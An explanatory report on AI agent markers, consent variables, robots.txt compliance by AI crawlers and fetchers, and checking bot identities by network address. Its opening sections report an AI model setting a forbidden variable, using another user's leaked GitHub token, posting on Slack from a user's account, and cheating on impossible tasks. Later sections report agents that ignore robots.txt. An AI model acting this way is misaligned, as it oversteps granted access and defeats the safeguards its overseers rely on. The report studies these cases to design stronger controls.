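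A missing marker is poor evidence of bad intent, because developers sometimes remove markers for ordinary reasons. Vercel promotes AI_AGENT, but its own tool eve strips the known markers before each call it makes to Vercel's command-line program in the background. Eve's developers had found that an inherited marker could turn a harmless query about who was logged in into an attempt to log in. Eve's automated tests also strip the markers, because a coding agent often launches the tests and the markers would invalidate any test of how the software treats a person.

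*CURSOR_AGENT, env var so it can't be modified by agent* is a Cursor user's request for a marker that agents can't remove. The user had command-line tools that agents should not run freely, and had noticed that an agent could remove the existing variable. No ordinary environment variable can meet this request, because the agent's shell has to be able to set variables for the programs it starts. Cursor could make removal less convenient by rejecting commands that mention the variable, but an agent could still run a script that removes it.

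### How often agents alter such variables

In at least one documented case, a model set a variable despite a warning in the variable's name. Anthropic's system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, describes the case. During trials inside the company, the model used a feature of an internal tool in a way the tool's makers clearly did not support, which required setting a variable whose name included DO_NOT_USE_FOR_SOMETHING_ELSE_OR_YOU_WILL_BE_FIRED.

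The card reports related behaviour with credentials. When the model could not create a pull request (a proposed code change) because it was not logged in to GitHub, it searched for a way to get access and found a misplaced access token. It used the token although it knew it belonged to a different user. In another session it found a token for the chat service Slack and used it to post a question in a public channel from its user's account. In each case the model was trying to finish the task, and Anthropic saw no sign that it was pursuing aims of its own. Trying to finish the task is also the most likely reason for an agent to set Prisma's consent variable without asking.

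Anthropic ran an automated monitor over about a tenth of the model's actions during internal coding work and describes such incidents as occasional. It gives no rate for altered variables, and Prisma's posts don't report how often agents approve their own resets. The nearest figures in the card are for programming tasks that Anthropic had made impossible. Opus 4.6 cheated on 50 per cent of them, and on 23 per cent when the instructions told it not to. If agents treat consent variables similarly, a written rule against self-approval would help considerably but still fail often. However, cheating on an impossible task is different from overriding a named safeguard, and Anthropic has since released several newer models.

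A developer could measure the rate without risking any data. The test needs an isolated computer, an invented database tool and a task in which a reset is the tempting shortcut. The tool's reset command deletes nothing and only writes to a log that the agent cannot edit. The tool refuses agents in Prisma's manner and names a consent variable, while a simulated user either does not answer or says no. Each run then ends in one of these ways:

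- The agent asks and waits, or finds a solution that needs no reset.
- The agent sets the consent variable without permission.
- The agent removes the marker that identified it and tries again.
- The agent reaches the same result by another route, such as a direct database command.

Each outcome should be reported as a share of refusals, because runs in which the agent never tried a reset don't test the guard. A second set of runs should leave the variable's name out of the error message and mention it only in the tool's manual. Comparing the two sets would test Madden's argument that agents learn from error messages to override guards. The sample has to be large, because even with no violations in 300 refusals, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 1 per cent.

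The result would probably be too favourable. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 could often tell a test from real use, and a model that suspects a test may behave better. To help correct for this, a company could log every command that arrives in real use with the consent variable set and check whether a person had agreed in the conversation before it.

### Controls the agent cannot rewrite

For irreversible actions, the safeguard should depend on something outside the agent's control. Four replacements can do this. They differ greatly in the resources they require, and they work best together.

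The first is to run the agent under its own operating system account. The system attaches an account to every process and checks it whenever the process opens a file, and a process cannot switch accounts without the necessary rights. This comes close to what the Cursor user wanted, since the owner can restrict a tool to people's accounts. If the tool is a public download, though, the agent can fetch its own copy, so the owner should also protect the password or key that the tool uses. The agent's account must not have administrator rights, or control of container software that would in effect grant them. The drawbacks are mostly inconveniences. Someone has to set up the account on each machine and sort out permissions on shared project files, and the agent loses access to programs where the developer is already logged in.

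The database can also limit what an agent does through its role, the identity under which it connects. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, only a table's owner, the owner of its schema or an administrator can drop the table. If the agent connects under any other role, the database rejects the command, regardless of the environment variables or which program sends it. The role may still have permission to delete rows, which would let the agent empty the table, so the owner should withhold that permission where possible and keep backups where the agent needs it.

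A restricted role is easy to create but slows changes to the database's structure, which must wait for a person or an automated pipeline with the stronger role. A separate database for experiments removes much of that delay. Sundarani recommends temporary ones that Prisma deletes after 72 hours.

Keeping credentials outside the agent's process protects against a wider range of actions. In the simplest version, the developer never stores the production password on the machine where the agent works. The only drawback is that connecting from that machine is less convenient. Claude Code also has a setting that removes credentials from the environment variables of the programs it starts, although Anthropic notes that it leaves GitHub tokens in place. The setting does not remove passwords from files, and the Opus 4.6 episodes suggest that an agent that lacks a credential may search for one.

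If the agent does need to act on production data, a separate service can hold the password and carry out a short list of permitted operations. In July 2026 Madden announced a service of this kind for databases that Prisma hosts. It would take a backup and then run migrations remotely, and the agent would need only a token to request them. Somebody has to build or pay for such a service and keep it running, and work stops when it fails. The permitted operations also have to be chosen carefully, because an agent can misuse any of them. A later section on delegation covers how an agent proves to such a service whose authority it has.

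The last replacement is approval through a channel the agent cannot write to, such as an app on the user's phone or a web page that requires the user's own login. The service that holds the credential must check the approval itself, because an agent's report that the user approved has the same weakness as Prisma's consent variable. For a reset, the service would send the user a message such as "Delete all 14 tables in shop_production?" and, if the user approves, carry out that operation once. It should write the message from the operation itself, since the agent's description might be mistaken or misleading. The approval should expire so that the agent cannot use it the next day on a database that has changed.

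Human approval takes people's time and attention. An agent that needs approval at two in the morning waits until someone wakes up, and a person who receives forty requests a day will soon approve them without reading them. It is therefore best to require approval only for the few actions that nobody can undo, and let account and database permissions handle the rest automatically.

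## Robots.txt and the crawler that applies it to itself

Prisma's guard reads a marker that the agent controls, but Prisma's program still decides whether to delete the database. With robots.txt, each crawler applies the file's rules to itself, so the caller also decides whether to fetch a page. Unless the site has some other control, its server will send any page to a crawler that ignores the rules.

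### How a crawler finds its rules

Martijn Koster, a webmaster, came up with robots.txt in 1994 after crawlers overwhelmed his site. Search engines adopted it, and it worked as an informal standard for over 20 years, according to *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*, a set of slides on its history. In 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, published it as RFC 9309.

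The file consists of groups. Each group starts with one or more names and continues with rules about paths on the site. Suppose the invented shop publishes this file:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /about/

User-agent: Googlebot
Disallow: /search/

User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /
```

Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, set out how the standard resolves such a file:

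1. The crawler looks for a group with its own name. If it finds one, it ignores the group marked with an asterisk.
2. If no group has its name, it uses the asterisk group. If there is none, it may fetch everything.
3. Within its group, the longest rule that matches the page's path wins, and "Allow" wins a tie.

GPTBot is OpenAI's training crawler, a program that collects pages to train AI models. It, Google's search crawler and Anthropic's ClaudeBot get these answers from the shop's file:

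| Caller | Group it uses | /prices.html | /about/team.html | /drafts/sale.html |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | GPTBot | No | Yes | No |
| Googlebot | Googlebot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ClaudeBot | Asterisk | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of these answers would probably surprise the owner. The owner released Googlebot from the rule about drafts by writing a separate group for it. ClaudeBot is allowed to copy the price list because the owner named only one company's training crawler.

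Under the standard, a crawler may fetch the whole site if the server has no robots.txt, but should stay away completely if the server reports an internal error. A "forbidden" response counts as having no file, so if a firewall blocks requests for robots.txt with that response, crawlers may fetch everything else.

The robots.txt standard, IETF's *RFC 9309*, describes rules that crawlers "are requested to honor" and adds that they "are not a form of access authorization".

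### Two decisions the site cannot check

The site has to trust the crawler's operator to choose which name the crawler looks up in the file. Nothing forces that name to match the one in the crawler's requests or the use the operator makes of the pages. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) found a mismatch of this kind at Meta. Meta documented the name Meta-ExternalFetcher for pages that its AI assistant fetches, but the assistant used two other names, which Meta also used when collecting training data. A rule for the documented name would have had no visible effect, and a site owner who refused the two names in use would have turned away both the assistant's visits and those for training data.

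The operator then decides whether the crawler obeys. An operator that wants a forbidden page can ignore the rule or have its crawler look up the rules for a less restricted name. With the second method, the operator can still say that it followed robots.txt.

### Names that no crawler sends

Some names, such as Google-Extended and Apple's Applebot-Extended, exist only in robots.txt. Google and Apple each use one crawler to collect pages for several purposes, so a site owner who disallowed Googlebot to stay out of AI training would also risk disappearing from Google's search results. The extra name lets the owner opt out of AI training separately. According to Mehri and colleagues, Google-Extended governs some uses of a page by Google's generative models and does not change what Googlebot fetches.

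In the shop's case, Googlebot fetches the price list as usual. Google's systems are then supposed to find the Google-Extended group and keep the page out of the uses it covers. The shop's log looks the same whether they do so or not. With GPTBot, which OpenAI lets owners refuse as a sign that their content should not train its models, an owner can at least look for forbidden visits under that name. With Google-Extended, the owner depends entirely on what Google does internally, and no study of web traffic can test it. A firewall is no substitute, because it can only admit or refuse Googlebot as a whole. (It can safely refuse a request that calls itself Google-Extended, since such a request must be forged. The next section covers forged names.)

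### When a person asks for the page

A user-triggered fetcher retrieves a page because a person has just asked an AI system about it. Operators disagree about whether these fetchers must follow robots.txt.

OpenAI says that "robots.txt rules may not apply" to its fetcher, ChatGPT-User, because a user initiates its actions. An earlier version of this policy applied robots.txt to ChatGPT-User as well as to OpenAI's two automatic crawlers, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's policy is for its bots to respect the file, with no exemption for its own fetcher, Claude-User. xAI, which makes the assistant Grok, does not address the question in its documentation.

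The standard does not settle the matter, because it addresses crawlers, which it defines as automated clients, and does not mention fetches that a person triggers. OpenAI's position has a reasonable basis, since a person could open the same page in a browser, which never checks robots.txt, and it seems odd to require more permission when that person asks an assistant to read it.

But the comparison with a browser holds only if the page goes to the person who asked for it. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all answered one customer's question from a page they had fetched for another. OpenAI kept its copies for about 30 minutes, and the other two often kept theirs for a day or more. Storing a page and using it to answer other customers is closer to what a search engine does, and search engines are expected to follow robots.txt.

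Chen and colleagues also measured which fetchers read robots.txt. Between September and November 2026 they put test pages on their own two sites and asked AI services about them. A tag in each page's address showed which service had caused each request. ChatGPT-User never requested robots.txt. Claude-User requested it within the hour before 99.9 per cent of its page requests. xAI's fetcher identified itself using the names of ordinary browsers, so the researchers could not have recognised a robots.txt request as coming from xAI.

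Both test sites allowed every crawler, so the experiment did not test whether Claude-User obeys a refusal. The result is more informative about ChatGPT-User, which never read the rules.

Two years earlier, ChatGPT-User had obeyed robots.txt. When Liu and colleagues asked ChatGPT to visit their sites in November 2024, it fetched the file first and skipped the pages the file disallowed. A site owner who tested the rule then and still relies on it has lost the protection without changing anything on the site.

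### How often crawlers comply

Liu and colleagues also waited for crawlers to arrive on their own. They set up two sites, one whose robots.txt disallowed all crawlers with an asterisk and one whose robots.txt disallowed AI crawlers by name. Over six months from September 2024, nine AI crawlers visited and seven obeyed, including GPTBot and ClaudeBot. Bytespider, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, fetched robots.txt and ignored it. ChatGPT-User visited once without fetching it, although nobody running the experiment had prompted the visit.

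Smaller operators did much worse. The researchers found 23 fetchers that outside developers ran for apps in ChatGPT's store. Only one read and obeyed robots.txt, and 20 never requested it. Many of these developers may not have thought about the file, but the effect on a site is the same as if they had ignored it on purpose.

A larger study reached a gloomier conclusion. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, analysed 40 days of traffic to 36 university websites, including visits from 130 bots that gave their names. On one busy site they replaced the usual robots.txt with three stricter versions, each for two weeks:

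- The first asked every bot to wait 30 seconds between pages, and the score was the share of gaps at least that long.
- The second allowed only one directory, and the score was the share of requests that went there or to robots.txt.
- The third allowed no pages, and the score was the share of requests that went to robots.txt.

The second and third versions exempted eight bots, including Googlebot. A score of 1 means full compliance. The table gives the averages and five of the individual results.

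| Crawler | Promise to respect robots.txt | 30-second delay | One directory | No pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | Yes | 0.480 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| GPTBot | Yes | 0.634 | 0.305 | 1.000 |
| Applebot | Yes | 0.841 | 0.444 | 0.043 |
| PerplexityBot | No | 0.933 | 0.900 | 0.202 |
| Bytespider | No | 0.398 | 0.000 | 0.028 |
| Average | | 0.618 | 0.314 | 0.261 |

Kim and colleagues concluded that bots are less likely to comply with stricter rules. The average scores fall as the rules get stricter, but the three scores measure different things. A bot that visits rarely will pass the delay test without changing its behavior, and the researchers found that many bots had waited 30 seconds between requests even before the rule existed. The averages for each type of bot also give more weight to bots that make more requests, so a bot that leaves after reading a refusal tends to count for less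 than one that keeps making requests.

ClaudeBot and GPTBot went against the trend and complied fully when the file refused all access. One likely reason is that refusals are part of the standard, while the crawl delay is a popular unofficial addition. An owner who wants to keep a particular crawler away should therefore check that crawler's record, because the average is a poor guide to how it behaves.

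Applebot may have scored low because it followed Googlebot's rules when it could not find its own name. The stricter files gave Googlebot its own generous group and did not mention Applebot, so in that case Applebot would have fetched nearly everything while following the rules as its operator understood them. The traffic alone cannot show whether this happened. Forged names may also have lowered some scores, although Kim and colleagues found few suspicious requests for most of the well-known bots.

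Even a crawler that obeys robots.txt can't follow a new rule until it fetches the updated file. In each of the two stricter experiments, 15 of 47 bots never fetched the file. On three other sites, fewer than 40 per cent of AI assistants and AI search crawlers consistently checked it again within a week. But in the 2026 tests, Claude-User refreshed its copy every 60 to 70 minutes.

### Agents that decide page by page

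A conventional crawler follows robots.txt if its programmers wrote it to. When an AI agent has a general tool for fetching pages, the model may decide each time whether to read the file and whether to follow it. In *ScrapeBench*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) tested six models as agents of this kind, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They told each agent to scrape the front pages of 1,626 popular sites that prohibited scraping, either in robots.txt or in their terms of service.

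When the instruction didn't mention rules, five of the six agents almost never held back, and the sixth, Grok, did so on 11 per cent of sites. When the instruction linked to the rules, GPT-5.2 fetched robots.txt every time but complied on only 14.2 per cent of sites. When the researchers pasted the full text of both documents into the instruction, GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini each complied on more than 70 per cent of sites.

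These figures do not measure how often agents disobey robots.txt, because on 1,024 of the sites only the terms of service prohibited scraping. An agent that followed every robots.txt and ignored every set of terms would have scored about 37 per cent. The researchers also counted a robots.txt file as prohibiting scraping if it refused a named AI crawler such as ClaudeBot, although under the standard such a rule applies only to a crawler with that name. Where agents gave a reason for a violation, about 70 per cent disregarded the terms and said that robots.txt allowed the visit, and many of these had read the file correctly but missed what the owner wanted.

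But the scores under the plain instruction were far below 37 per cent, so the agents must also have scraped many sites whose robots.txt disallowed at least some AI crawlers. People did better on the same task, but partly because they were cautious in general. They declined to scrape 48.9 per cent of the sites that prohibited it and 38.9 per cent of those that did not.

An operator who wants an agent to respect robots.txt should build the check into the fetch tool, so that the result does not depend on how a user words the request. An agent that also has a shell could still fetch the page another way.

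### What owners now write

Only 13 per cent of 668,523 websites in a September 2026 sample had rules for AI crawlers, according to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*. News publishers are a large exception. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026) found that 60.0 per cent of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file fully refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 per cent of misinformation sites. If crawlers obey these files, the pages they can collect for training will contain a smaller share of reliable news.

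Startups mostly want AI systems to find them. Mehri and colleagues, whose company sells measurements of how visible a business is in AI answers, read the robots.txt files of 569 startup websites on 7 October 2026. They found that 82.1 per cent named no AI crawler. Only 18 sites refused a training crawler, and 15 of those allowed every AI search crawler in the study. The owners of those 15 sites were using the separate names for training and search crawlers as operators intended, to appear in AI answers without supplying training data.

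The lack of a rule in robots.txt does not always mean that a site's owner consents to crawling. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists and found that 59 per cent had never heard of robots.txt, though almost all wanted some way to keep AI crawlers out. Most of the hosting services that artists use do not let them edit the file. Other site owners block AI crawlers at the server without saying so in robots.txt.

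### What the file is worth in law

A US court has considered whether ignoring robots.txt violates the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. The publisher Ziff Davis sued OpenAI under the act, alleging that OpenAI had reconfigured GPTBot to bypass robots.txt after employees found that compliance hindered their work.

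Judge Sidney Stein rejected Ziff Davis's claim against OpenAI in December 2025. MLex's *US judge rules for OpenAI, says robots.txt files don't control access* (2025) reports that Stein compared the file to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass". Three days later, he refused to let Ziff Davis amend its complaint (Stein, *Opinion & Order*, 2025). Under the statute, a measure controls access if a visitor normally needs some information, process or treatment, applied with the owner's authority, to reach the work, as with a password. Robots.txt has no effect unless the bot's creator chooses to program the bot to read and obey it, so the claim failed even if everything Ziff Davis alleged was true.

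The ruling treats robots.txt as a signal and denies it the legal protection of a barrier. It comes from one district court and concerns one provision, and Ziff Davis's claims of contributory infringement and removal of copyright information went ahead. But Eric Goldman's blog post *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* points out that scrapers could also cite the ruling against claims of trespass or unauthorised computer access, which can depend on whether a site had a technological "gate".

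A request can still have legal weight if the operator has agreed to honour it. Liu and colleagues cite a draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI that required signatories to respect robots.txt. Regulators can compare a crawler's conduct with that written commitment. The commitment does not bind operators that never signed, and it is hard to enforce against a crawler that hides its name.

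Engineers are also trying to let owners say more about how others may use a page. A proposal submitted to the IETF in 2024 would standardise instructions attached to individual pages, alongside the site-wide file. The intermediary Cloudflare has introduced a robots.txt line called Content-Signal, where owners can state separate preferences for search, AI answers and AI training. Mehri and colleagues found it on 26 of their 569 startup sites. Like Google-Extended, Content-Signal covers how a page is used after the crawler has fetched it, and the owner cannot see whether anyone complies.

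## Checking a bot's name against its network address

A site that doesn't want to leave the decision to the crawler has to find out who is calling. The simplest way is to check whether the caller's network address matches the name it gives. The large search engines and AI companies publish the addresses their bots use, and a caller that wants a reply can't normally fake its own address.

### The check and its three results

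1. Read the bot's name in the user-agent string.
2. Fetch the operator's published address list for that name.
3. Test whether the connecting address falls inside a range on the list.
4. Record the name as verified, forged or could not be determined.

The lists contain ranges of addresses. For example, Anthropic's crawler uses 216.73.216.0/22, according to GreyNoise. An address has 32 bits, and "/22" means that every address in the range shares the first 22. The other 10 can vary, so the range contains 1,024 addresses, from 216.73.216.0 to 216.73.219.255.

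A site must check the caller's address against the list for the specific bot the caller claims to be. OpenAI publishes separate lists for GPTBot, ChatGPT-User and its two other bots, so an address on one list does not verify another bot's name. The site also needs the caller's actual address. If an intermediary filters the site's traffic, connections reach the server from the intermediary's address, and the server has to read the caller's address from a header, which is safe only if outsiders cannot write that header.

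The rule of three results comes from Duane Forrester, a search consultant who checked his new website's logs for the Search Engine Journal article *81.8% Of My 'AI Assistant' Traffic Was Fake*. He called a name forged only if the list loaded and did not contain the address. If the list failed to load or a record was missing, he left the question open.

Operators sometimes use addresses they have not yet listed. Before calling a name forged, an owner should therefore fetch a fresh copy of the list and, if the operator supports it, try the DNS check described below. If the operator has a history of using unlisted addresses, the result should stay at "could not be determined" until there is other evidence.

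A check that only marks requests as verified or unverified can be badly misleading. Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026), in *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?*, studied four weeks of logs from Glasp, the site they run. Cloudflare, which filters Glasp's traffic, left 50.6 per cent of the requests that named ChatGPT-User unverified. But nearly all of these came from the network that OpenAI's fetcher uses and matched the verified requests almost one to one, so the log had probably recorded the same fetches twice. Only 1.0 per cent of the requests under that name were both unverified and from another network. A site owner who counted every unverified request as forged would have reported a rate about 50 times as high.

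### The older check, through DNS

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as googlebot.com into addresses. It also allows reverse lookups, from an address to a name. Google's engineers recommended using both, as Cutts (2006), in *How to verify Googlebot*, explained:

1. Look up the name for the connecting address. For 66.249.66.1, the answer is crawl-66-249-66-1.googlebot.com.
2. Check that the name belongs to Google's domain, here googlebot.com.
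3. Look up the address for that name. If the answer is 66.249.66.1 again, the request came from Google.

The third step, called forward confirmation, is essential because whoever controls a block of addresses also writes its reverse records. A stranger could therefore give their own address a name under googlebot.com. But only Google decides which addresses those names lead to, so the forward lookup would not return the stranger's address.

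Site owners had asked Google for a list of addresses instead. Cutts replied that the addresses change and not everyone would know to check. When Google had moved Googlebot to new addresses a couple of years earlier, it had trouble alerting webmasters who had written the old ones into their software. Cutts's *MSFT adds bot verification* reports that Microsoft adopted the DNS check within a few months and that the search engine Ask followed. Google began to publish lists only in November 2021, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Googlebot's IP Addresses In JSON File Officially From Google* (2021).

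The DNS check uses the operator's current records, so the site owner has no list to maintain. But it needs two lookups for each new address, which is slow on a busy site. Google now recommends DNS for occasional checks and the lists for large numbers of requests.

### Four requests from a log

Suppose the invented shop finds these requests in its log, with the user-agent strings shortened:

```
216.73.217.40   GET /prices.html       ClaudeBot/1.0
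203.0.113.77    GET /.env              Googlebot/2.1
17.58.101.179   GET /about/team.html   Applebot/0.1
198.51.100.23   GET /prices.html       ChatGPT-User/1.0
```

The shop's owner fetches the four lists and gets these results:

| Name | Published list | DNS check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | Contains the address | Not needed | Verified |
| Googlebot | Does not contain the address | The address has no name | Forged |
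| Applebot | Does not contain the address | Leads to applebot.apple.com and back | Verified |
| ChatGPT-User | Fails to load | OpenAI does not document one | Could not be determined |

Google documents a name for the addresses of all its crawlers, so an address that has no name and is missing from an up-to-date list of those addresses is not Googlebot's. The second request also asked for a file that often holds passwords, which is suspicious, but the result does not depend on it.

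The address in the third line is real. Apple uses it as an example of how to recognise Applebot by DNS, but PPC Land found that it lies outside every range on Apple's list, so a shop that checked only the list would have treated a request from it as forged.

A real site owner also reported the failure in the last line. In the OpenAI forum thread *Cannot access chatgpt-user.json*, the owner said the list returned an error, while another user could open it. The shop's owner can repeat the test later, but should keep dated copies of each list because the ranges may have changed since the request arrived.

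Forrester's log contained 20 requests under the name CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. Many AI developers use Common Crawl's public collection of web pages for training. None of the requests came from an address on Common Crawl's list. Four came from addresses with DNS names that belonged to someone else, so Forrester called them forged. The other 16 addresses had no DNS name, so he left those cases open. He then found that Common Crawl's three latest monthly collections did not include his site and that all 20 addresses belonged to ordinary hosting companies, and he concluded that all the requests were forged. The hosting records are the stronger evidence, because a page that CCBot had fetched in the previous fortnight might not yet have appeared in a published collection.

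### How often callers forge names

HUMAN Security's *AI Crawler Spoofing Exposed* (2025) and DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report* measured forged names across many customers' websites. Forrester's September 2026 article covers one small site. The table lists their figures alongside the Glasp figures and those of Kim and colleagues, who looked for forged names in their university's traffic.

| Source | Requests examined | What counted as forged | Forged requests |
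|---|---|---|---|
| HUMAN Security | Requests naming 16 AI crawlers at customers' sites, 16–29 July 2025 | The address did not match the operator's documented ranges or network | 5.7% overall; about 16.5% for ChatGPT-User |
| DataDome | AI agent requests at customers' sites, February 2026 | Not explained | 16.4 million for Meta-ExternalAgent; 7.9 million for ChatGPT-User; nearly 2.4% for PerplexityBot |
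| Search Engine Journal | One new site, 14 days in 2026 | The address was not on the operator's list | 27 of 33 for AI assistants (81.8%); 692 of 799 for Googlebot (86.6%) |
| Kim and colleagues | 36 university sites, 40 days in early 2025 | Over 90% of the bot's traffic came from a different network | 33 of 9,103 for Googlebot (0.4%); 381 of 15,132 for Baiduspider (2.5%) |
| Watanabe and Nakayashiki | One site, four weeks in late 2026 | Cloudflare did not verify the request, and it came from outside the operator's usual networks | 1.0% for ChatGPT-User; 1.4% for Googlebot |

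The forgery rates for Googlebot run from 0.4 to 86.6 per cent, mainly because some sites get far more real visits than others. Scanners try obscure sites as often as popular ones, while real crawlers and assistants visit popular sites far more. Forrester's site received 27 forged assistant requests and only 6 real ones in two weeks. If it had received 10,000 real ones, the same 27 would have been about 0.3 per cent of the total. One site's percentage is therefore a poor guide to another's, and Forrester tells readers to run the check on their own logs.

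Filtering also lowered the rate of impostors that Kim and colleagues measured, because the university had already blocked many suspected impostors before they saw the traffic. Their method also misses impostors that use the same cloud network as the real bot. According to HUMAN, nearly all the forged ChatGPT-User traffic came from the part of Microsoft's Azure cloud that the real fetcher uses.

DataDome mostly reports counts of forged requests, but its other figures allow a rough estimate of the forgery rates. Its customers received 7.9 billion AI agent requests in January and February 2026, and ChatGPT-User made up 19.1 per cent of the traffic from the leading agents in February. If half the requests came in February, about 750 million of that month's requests named ChatGPT-User, and 7.9 million forgeries would be roughly 1 per cent of those. The same method gives a rate under 2 per cent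 for Meta's agent, even though it had the most forgeries.

HUMAN's 5.7 per cent figure depends almost entirely on one name, ChatGPT-User, which was used in about 1.99 million of the slightly more than 2 million forged requests a day. The rate for the other 15 names together was therefore probably below 1 per cent.

Some of those ChatGPT-User requests may have been real. HUMAN treats addresses just outside OpenAI's ranges as a deliberate disguise, and lists three, all ending in zero, that sent between 14,000 and 21,000 requests each. Some logging systems replace the last part of an address with a zero to protect privacy. A real request from 74.7.36.70, which is inside OpenAI's range, would then appear to come from 74.7.36.0, which is outside it. HUMAN doesn't say whether its data had been through such a system.

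OpenAI's own products have also used unlisted addresses near the listed ones. In *Is chatgpt-action.json unreliable?*, a developer whose server accepted only listed addresses found that it was refusing some "very close to the listed ranges". OpenAI then updated the list.

On the other hand, the suspect ChatGPT-User traffic stayed at about 2 million requests a day while the verified traffic moved between 9 and 12 million. Real requests that had been misclassified should have risen and fallen with the verified traffic, so the steady volume supports HUMAN's view that much of this was separate activity. In a clearer case from HUMAN, more than 10,000 addresses in three ranges of one network sent requests to a customer's blog under the names of Perplexity's, Mistral's and OpenAI's fetchers. Three competing companies are unlikely to share those addresses.

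HUMAN and DataDome both sell bot detection, so alarming figures help their sales. HUMAN says in its article that its product stopped 99.89 per cent of the forged requests. The two companies' customers may also attract more scrapers than most sites, since companies often buy bot detection after having trouble with scrapers.

### Scanners under six crawler names

In the GreyNoise case mentioned at the start, requests under six AI crawler names belonging to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity came from the same 824 addresses between 28 July and 23 August 2026. They had the same client fingerprint, and the volume was almost identical for each name. This pattern fits a single program working through a list of forged names, rather than independent crawlers from four companies.

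The scanners requested files that hold passwords, private keys and cloud access keys. Many applications keep such secrets in a file called .env, which a badly configured server will send to anyone who requests it. The scanners were not collecting pages, and under the six names they never requested robots.txt, which the real ClaudeBot does request. Traffic with this fingerprint, which also used other names, included millions of requests for credentials.

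GreyNoise checked every address against the lists of the four companies and Amazon and found no match. The 824 addresses were spread over 795 blocks of 256 addresses, so a site could not have stopped the scanners by blocking a few networks. A site that ran the address check would have caught every request under the six names.

One of the names, Google-Extended, exists only in robots.txt and no crawler sends it, so all 263,849 sessions that used it were forged. The scanners used two Amazon crawler names even more often, and neither matched a user-agent string that Amazon documents. A site can refuse names like these without looking up an address.

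GreyNoise recorded only the requests. It did not show that any server returned a secret file, that anyone stole credentials or that any organisation was harmed, and it did not identify who was responsible. The figures also do not show how often an ordinary site receives such requests, because GreyNoise counted what reached its own monitoring system.

It is also unclear how much the false names helped. They would have got the scanners past a filter that exempts known crawlers, but a site without such a filter would have treated the scanners like any other visitor. Most of the roughly 700,000 popular sites that DataDome tested gave a page to a caller with a forged AI name. Under any name, the scanners could obtain secrets only from a server that was exposing them. GreyNoise therefore advises owners to keep these files out of the folders their web server can reach, and to replace any cloud key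 that was ever reachable there.

### Lists that go out of date

In August 2026 Apple's list of IP addresses for Applebot grew from 12 ranges to 33, and from 2,400 addresses to 7,056. PPC Land found no announcement or explanation. A site still using the old copy had only about a third of the addresses and would have treated real Applebot requests from the rest as forged. Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Adds Thousands Of New IP Addresses For Applebot To Crawl From* (2026) quotes a consultant, Ryan Siddle, who said the list had not changed for many years, so site owners had little reason to expect the change.

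The date inside the file could also mislead. It was 31 July, but a monitoring service run by Siddle's firm first noticed the new ranges in mid-August. A program that looked only for a recent date might have missed the change, so comparing the ranges themselves is safer.

An old list can also let the wrong caller in. If an operator gives up a cloud address and another customer rents it, a site still using the old list will verify the new customer as the operator. In March 2025, Google began refreshing its lists daily instead of weekly to shorten the time someone has to exploit an old one.

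Frequently fetching the list does not help if the operator is slow to update it. In *[bug] unpublished IP addresses* (2026), the developer msandersfresha reported that ChatGPT was connecting to an app from addresses missing from OpenAI's list dated 24 June. The list of 8 July covered them. One reply, apparently from OpenAI's staff, called the ranges "best effort" and strongly recommended mutual TLS, in which each side proves its identity with a cryptographic certificate.

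*A JSON-Based Format for Publishing IP Ranges of Automated HTTP Clients* (Illyes, 2026) proposes that operators reissue their lists at least every 24 hours, even if only the date has changed, so that a site could tell a list that is still correct from a neglected one. Sites would fetch the lists about once a day and keep DNS as a second check. The proposal is an individual draft with no formal standing, and operators do not have to follow it.

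A site owner can assign a named person to look after each list and set a schedule for fetching it, as GreyNoise recommends. If a fetch fails, the site can briefly use the last good copy, but it should record any address missing from that copy as undetermined until it fetches a new copy.

### Addresses that several parties share

A cloud company rents its addresses to many customers, so an address in the right cloud does not show that the right company is using it. One reply in the OpenAI forum thread *Whitelisted OpenAI IPs from chatgpt_connectors.json but seeing calls from other IPs* suggested also allowing Azure's address ranges. That would stop the site from turning away real ChatGPT connections, but it would also let in any other Azure customer who used ChatGPT's name.

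Even an operator's own list of addresses can include some that send requests for other people. One of Google's lists includes addresses that websites hosted on its cloud use when a visitor asks them to fetch something, such as a news feed. A match with that list shows that Google's equipment sent the request, but a feature built by one of Google's customers may have made it. A site owner checking a bot's name should therefore accept only the list that Google gives for that bot.

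Watanabe and Nakayashiki could not determine whether most requests naming Claude-User were genuine. Cloudflare failed to verify 99.8 per cent of them, although about 87 per cent of those unverified requests came from cloud networks that Anthropic uses. They may well have been real, but another customer of the same clouds could have sent them. Requests naming Perplexity-User were more doubtful, since Cloudflare verified none of them and almost all came from networks outside those the study had listed for that bot. Someone could have forged those requests, or Perplexity could have been running its fetcher somewhere else.

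A site also learns little from a verified address about who asked for the page. OpenAI warns that a match identifies a network it operates, not a particular user or workspace, and does not replace a login. A shop that lets ChatGPT-User into customer accounts because the address is correct also lets in anyone who can ask ChatGPT to fetch a page.

### Bots without addresses of their own

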